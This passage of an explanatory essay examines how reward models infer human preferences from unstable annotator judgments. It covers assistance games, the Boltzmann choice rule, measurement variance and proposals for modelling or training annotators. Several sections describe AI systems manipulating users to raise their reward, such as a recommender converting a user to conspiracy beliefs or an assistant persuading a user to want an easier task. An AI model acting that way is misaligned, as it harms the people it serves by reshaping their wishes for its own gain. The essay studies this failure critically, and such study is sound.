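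The percentages from Ghafouri and colleagues are even less comparable, because they depend on a similarity threshold and a 15-point cutoff, and many of the pairs were not repeats. Kendall's W measures agreement between people, so none of the retests has an equivalent figure. A researcher could get a figure comparable with 0.61 by having a few hundred annotators rate the same chatbot answers twice, some weeks apart, and scoring each annotator both times on a trait such as how severely they mark down rude answers. The correlation between the two sets of scores would show whether annotators have lasting differences that a reward model could learn.

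## What unstable measurements imply for inferring a reward function

Fitting a reward model assumes that one hidden reward underlies a person's answers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this assumption precise by defining what researchers now call an assistance game. In this game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the machine has to infer it from what she does.

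### A game with one fixed secret

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. Suppose Anna is the person. Her reward is

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She first makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.7, the 90 paperclips are worth 63 to her, the mix is worth 50 and the 90 staples are worth 27. The robot has to go by the average of the values of θ that it considers possible. It makes only paperclips if this average is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and the mix otherwise.

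Anna may do best by acting differently than she would alone. If her θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips, and alone she would make two. If she did that here, a robot that started with no idea of θ would conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each item, she gives up 0.04 but shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent, and it makes a mix of both, worth 50 to her. Her choice therefore depends on how she expects the robot to use it.

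The game draws θ once, at the start, and so assumes that Anna's reward function never changes. If her θ fell from 0.7 to 0.3 after her demonstration, the robot would still make 90 paperclips, now worth 27 to her, when it could have made staples worth 63. The assumption also makes the game much easier to solve. Because θ is fixed and is the only thing Anna knows that the robot doesn't, the robot can act optimally while tracking just the state of the world and the probabilities it assigns to values of θ.

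The assistance-game framework does not require a constant reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps a single objective that the person knows from the start, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the reward parameter θ change from round to round. The second paper still fixes the whole sequence of θ values before play begins, so the assistant's actions cannot change what the person wants.

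### The exponential choice rule

To learn from imperfect choices, the machine also needs a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its expected reward. For two options, this gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R_A − R_B)))

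where R_A and R_B are the rewards and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. (This β has nothing to do with present bias.) If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1 and A is better by one unit, she picks A 73% of the time, and if A is better by two units, 88%. Holt and Laury's rule for lottery choices is the same rule applied to the logarithm of each option's value, with β equal to 1/µ.

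Suppose Anna picks answer A over answer B 8 times out of 10. With β set to 1, the best estimate is that A's reward for her is 1.39 units higher than B's, with a standard error of about 0.8. If she picks A 800 times out of 1,000, the estimate is the same but the standard error falls to about 0.08. The standard error shrinks with more data because the calculation assumes that every choice reflects the same two rewards.

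Suppose Anna favours A 80% of the time when she chooses between the answers, but only 20% of the time when she rates them separately. If the machine pools equal numbers of both kinds of judgment, it will infer that she is indifferent, and more data will strengthen that inference. It would infer the same if she favoured A 80% of the time in January and 20% in December. Unless it records the method and date of each judgment, it can't distinguish these cases from each other or from Anna choosing at random.

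### Error, method and time

More data removes only some of these problems. To see how much, suppose researchers score many people on how strongly they favour caution in a chatbot's answers. They use several elicitation methods and several sessions. Each score is the sum of four independent parts, with these invented shares of the variance:

- 0.1 comes from lasting differences between people that appear under every method (person).
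- 0.3 comes from lasting differences that appear only under one method (person-by-method).
- 0.1 comes from passing states, such as tiredness, that affect all of a person's answers in one session (person-by-occasion).
- 0.5 is random error, different for every question.

The correlation between two scores is the variance they share divided by the total variance. Scores from the same method in two sessions share 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 of a total variance of 1, so the retest correlation is 0.4. With unlimited questions in each session, the random error averages out and the total variance falls to 0.5, which raises the correlation to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

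| Scores compared | Shared variance | Correlation with the original questions | Correlation with unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method, same session | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Same method, different sessions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Different methods, same session | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Different methods, different sessions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The correlation between methods in different sessions has risen only from 0.1 to 0.2, and three quarters of the lasting differences now measured so well are specific to the method. A company that checked only the retest correlation would miss this and think it had nearly solved the problem. Testing the reward model on new answers collected in the same way would not reveal it either, because those answers contain the same person-by-method differences. The shares are invented, but the behavioural measures in Basel and Berlin showed the same pattern,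 with much higher retest correlations than correlations with one another.

Different readings of a question can also produce lasting differences in answers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators judging which answer is more "helpful", which one may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own earlier judgments a month later, so a retest would not reveal that they are answering different questions.

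Averaging over many sessions removes the effect of passing states but not of lasting changes. Suppose the difference in reward between A and B slides steadily from +1 to −1 for Anna over a year. The average of her answers over that year is near zero, which describes her accurately only in the middle of the year. If the machine uses only the last month, its estimate gets closer to what she wants now, but with a twelfth of the data, its standard error is about 3.5 times as large. How much old data to keep depends on how fast she is changing, which the machine has to estimate from the same noisy answers.

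### Whether weak correlations rule out a latent reward

People may have a latent reward even when correlations between methods are only 0.1, because a preference that everyone shares produces no correlation. Suppose 1,000 people all value an honest answer 1.39 units more than a flattering one, and each judges one pair by each of two methods. About 80% will prefer the honest answer under either method. Their answers under the two methods won't correlate, but 1,000 answers are still enough to estimate the 1.39-unit difference with a standard error of about 0.08. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices mainly needs this shared part. Personalised models need the differences between people, so low correlations are a problem for them.

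We may also learn little about strong preferences from the money tasks. Under the exponential rule with a β of 1, someone who prefers A by 0.1 units picks it 52% of the time and repeats her answer about half the time, even though her reward is stable. Someone who prefers A by 5 units picks it more than 99% of the time. Many rows in a lottery list resemble the weak preference, while the kidney cases on which nearly everyone agreed resemble the strong one.

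This defence works best where companies least need feedback, such as when annotators compare a correct answer with gibberish, but the comparisons from which a good chatbot can learn something new are often close. Answers can also be unstable on important subjects. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Converse (1964) asked people the same political questions months apart, and on several issues the answers were close to random.

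Results about averages are harder to reconcile with a single reward. If people applied the same reward under every method, with symmetric random error, the average person should favour the same option however they were asked. Yet Grether and Plott's participants priced the $ bet higher far more often than they chose it, and loss aversion reversed when the task changed from lotteries to cards. The general factor R was stable over six months, but it can't supply the missing reward because it ranks people rather than scoring outcomes. The evidence is therefore compatible with a latent reward but counts against inferring it directly from the answers to any one method.

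### Whether noise can explain everything

Behaviour alone can't settle whether a person has a reward function and all the inconsistency in her measured preferences is error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

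Anna's choice of 80 euros over a coin toss for 200 euros or nothing fits all of these pairs:

- She dislikes risk and chooses well.
- She cares only about the average payoff, but her imprecise grasp of the amounts makes the gamble look worse than it is.
- She loves risk and always picks the option she wants less.
- She wants nothing in particular and acts from habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. They add that without some assumption about the planner, a machine can't protect itself by acting carefully, because whatever it does, under some possible reward it loses at least half as much as it could lose in the worst case.

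Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner. Reversing the sign of both leaves behaviour unchanged and takes only a few extra characters, so "she loves risk and picks the worse option" is about as simple as "she dislikes risk and picks the better one". Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For example, the machine could assign a reward of 1 to whatever Anna does and 0 to everything else, which makes her perfectly rational. A believable explanation is longer because it has to include details of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it affects her less with wine.

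Armstrong and Mindermann support that last step with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. The results about simplicity also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. But the basic point is hard to dispute, and they don't consider the problem hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set of them.

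The exponential rule contains such assumptions. A positive β excludes a person who always picks what she wants less, and few would object to that. The rule also assumes that a person's errors scatter evenly around a single reward, which is a much stronger claim and doesn't fit the lopsided preference reversals. A defender of the rule can add a bias that affects only prices, and a critic can say that Anna wants different things when she names a price. Both explanations fit her answers equally well, but they lead to different actions. If the defender is right, a machine should ignore her price and give her the P bet, which she chose.

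Ghafouri and colleagues raise a related difficulty. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may weakly prefer A, in which case it can make sense to record that preference and train on it. But she may instead have no opinion and favour the first answer shown, or her choice may depend on the wording. A model that explains choices by a reward plus random noise treats all three cases alike. Asking the annotator which of her conflicting answers she stands by would add information, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values also change with details such as question order.

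### Letting the reward depend on context

If Anna wants different things in different situations, the machine could learn a separate reward for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write this as R(s, c), where s is the state of the world and c is the context, such as the user's instructions. If what she wants changes over time, the machine could use a reward that depends on the date, or one that varies with her circumstances by a fixed rule, as in economists' state-dependent preferences.

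Inferring a reward function that depends on context takes much more data, because an answer in one context is weak evidence of preferences in others. As with Stigler and Becker's hypothesis, nobody can test the model unless its designers list the relevant contexts beforehand.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a further danger in systems that add up reward across contexts. Suppose an assistant earns 10 units when Anna asks for a summary and 4 when she asks for an honest critique of her business plan. If she wants a critique, the assistant can gain 6 units by persuading her to want a summary instead. They suggest making outcomes in different contexts incomparable for the system, so that it has no reason to prefer one context to another. They admit it is unclear how to build this into a large system.

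### Rewards that the system can change

An assistant that works with someone for months might also change what that person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use θ for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can affect what θ becomes next.

In their main example, a recommender system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and he values the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he then values each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his reward as he feels it at each moment, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him.

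Following Bob's original wishes avoids this only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when the system learns his reward, it will keep him a believer and pull him back if he begins to doubt. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts and find a weakness in each.

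| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection to being changed |
| The person at the start | It locks in old wishes, or serves a goal they have come to hate |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | It can't help them do better than that, and may still influence them |
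| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | It is less capable, and can still use clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designers prefer | The designers have to decide which version is right |
| Every possible version, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

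Planning over a longer or shorter period doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan to change a user's preferences gradually, but it also can't account for the trust it will lose by showing clickbait.

These examples show what could happen but don't measure how often it does. Carroll and colleagues chose the rewards, and they acknowledge that the influence can look welcome when the same numbers come with a different story, so the mathematics doesn't determine which changes are legitimate. Real preferences may also be harder to change than Bob's. The charts of a stock market crash, for example, had little or no effect on how much most people invested. But if people construct their answers from cues, a system that controls the cues could get better ratings by presenting its own answers differently, without changing anything lasting. Carroll and colleagues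 remain cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

### Modelling how people answer

Designers could instead keep a single reward function and describe more accurately how people turn it into answers. For example, people overprice bets with large prizes, so a program could lower Anna's price for the $ bet before inferring what she wants.

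Having the right model of how people choose can matter more than how irrational they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a program inferred rewards from several kinds of irrational behaviour. Wrongly assuming the exponential rule harmed the inference far more than any of the irrationalities did when the program had the correct model. In one case, a simulated walker who could see only a few steps ahead went to a small reward nearby and missed a larger one further off. Assuming the exponential rule, the program inferred that the small reward was almost as good as the large one.

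A program can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks a product in flashy packaging because she can't judge the cheaper one on its merits, and a robot infers that she likes flashy packaging. At worst, this error can lead the robot to infer the opposite of the true reward.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that tiny biases in the model of the person can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but the cases they use to show this are deliberately constructed. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Improving the model should then make the inferred reward steadily more accurate, even if the model is never perfect.

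A model can also allow for learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person whose reward is fixed but whose behaviour changes as she learns how to act on it. This is close to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. If Anna is constructing her preferences instead, a researcher using this model will mistake the effect of the latest cues for what she wanted all along.

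All these corrections require someone to decide which answers are mistakes, and the evidence often doesn't settle that. Oprea argues that much apparent loss aversion comes from the difficulty of the task. If he is right, a program should correct for it, but if his critics are right, the correction would override something people care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest limiting the choice of planners by assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption rules out someone who reliably works against her own interests, and it gives more weight to decisions she has thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted that anyone could carry out such a programme in practice, and had objected that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. The second objection seems stronger against explaining biases by the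 conditions in which people evolved than against only adding a penalty for thinking.

### Several methods and wider uncertainty

Designers who don't trust any single model can use several elicitation methods with the same people. In the variance example, a person's average over m methods and k sessions, with unlimited questions, correlates with the average from different methods and sessions at

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3/m + 0.1/k)

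This is 0.2 with one method and one session, 0.38 with five methods in one session, and 0.56 with five methods in each of five sessions. With only one method, it can't exceed 0.25, no matter how many questions or sessions are added.

This would take more of annotators' time, since Anna would have to complete 25 sets of questions. The average also depends on which methods the company includes. Four rating scales and one choice task will produce a different "common" preference from four choice tasks and one rating scale. Even when methods agree, the shared part could be a self-image, as with R, or a habit of agreeing with whatever comes first, rather than a preference.

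The machine could also treat its estimate of θ as less certain. The assistance game already uses this remedy, where a robot that puts θ near one half makes 50 of each item and avoids a bad mistake. But if θ is really 0.7, this caution gives Anna 50 units of value instead of 63.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game in which the machine starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions and adds independent noise to the person's judgments. Independent noise averages out, so with enough data such a machine will become confident even if all its data come from one method. In the variance example, unlimited answers over unlimited sessions under one method should remove only a quarter of the machine's uncertainty about the part of a person's score that all methods share. A machine that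 treated the person-by-method part as if all methods shared it would calculate that no uncertainty remained. To be uncertain enough, it needs an estimate of how much methods disagree, which only data from several methods can provide.

### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to conform to a preference model instead of fitting the model to people. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, and then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers wanted them to judge the paths either by partial return, which is the points scored on the path itself, or by regret, which is how far the moves fell short of the best possible play.

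Partial return and regret can rank the same two paths differently. Suppose a vehicle is 10 steps from its goal. One path goes three steps in the wrong direction and collects two coins, which scores −1. Another goes three steps towards the goal and scores −3. The first path has the higher partial return. But it leaves the vehicle 13 steps from the goal, where it can finish with at most 36 points, compared with 40 on the second path, so the second path has lower regret.

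Showing participants the relevant number for each path moved their answers towards either standard, partial return or regret, in groups of about 40. Teaching participants to calculate the number also worked, in groups of 10. When they learned a standard in one game and gave judgments in another, the effect carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out. Changing only the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to encourage a third standard moved answers significantly towards regret instead.

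Better conformity usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, yet the program often learned a worse reward from their answers than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from partial returns.

The larger limitation is that the researchers told everyone the reward before the game began. The experiments show that people can learn to apply a given reward in a particular way, but they can't show whether people have stable rewards of their own. With real questions, training might remove person-by-method differences by imposing one way of answering on everybody. Annotators would then agree with each other more and give more consistent answers over time, and the company might mistake its own instructions for their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues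 also cite research in which annotators overrode their own judgments when they believed their answers would train a system, as Anna did when she made one paperclip and one staple.

### Giving up preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more radical proposal that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects, instead of serving their preferences. They argue that preferences depend too much on context, time and other people to be the target, and that people construct them from deeper values and reasons. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which includes admitting when a choice is hard, leaving that choice to the person, and letting her values change without manipulating them.

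Companies already ask annotators to apply a standard when they ask which answer is more truthful or less harmful, regardless of which answer the annotators would prefer to read. On this view, it matters less that annotators have no settled personal preference between two answers, as long as they can apply the standard. A company could also openly train annotators in the standard, as courts and schools train people to judge by common rules.

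However, somebody has to set the standards, and people disagree about them. Companies would also still have to learn what "harmful" means in a particular case from human judgments, which also vary. For example, the annotator who gave 100 and 0 to two similar requests about a reactor was judging harm rather than expressing a personal taste.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences to help them. If Anna asks an assistant to invest her savings, a good one will explain the risks without pushing her towards shares. But if she tells it to go ahead, it has to decide how much risk to take, and her lottery choices and her self-rating still conflict.
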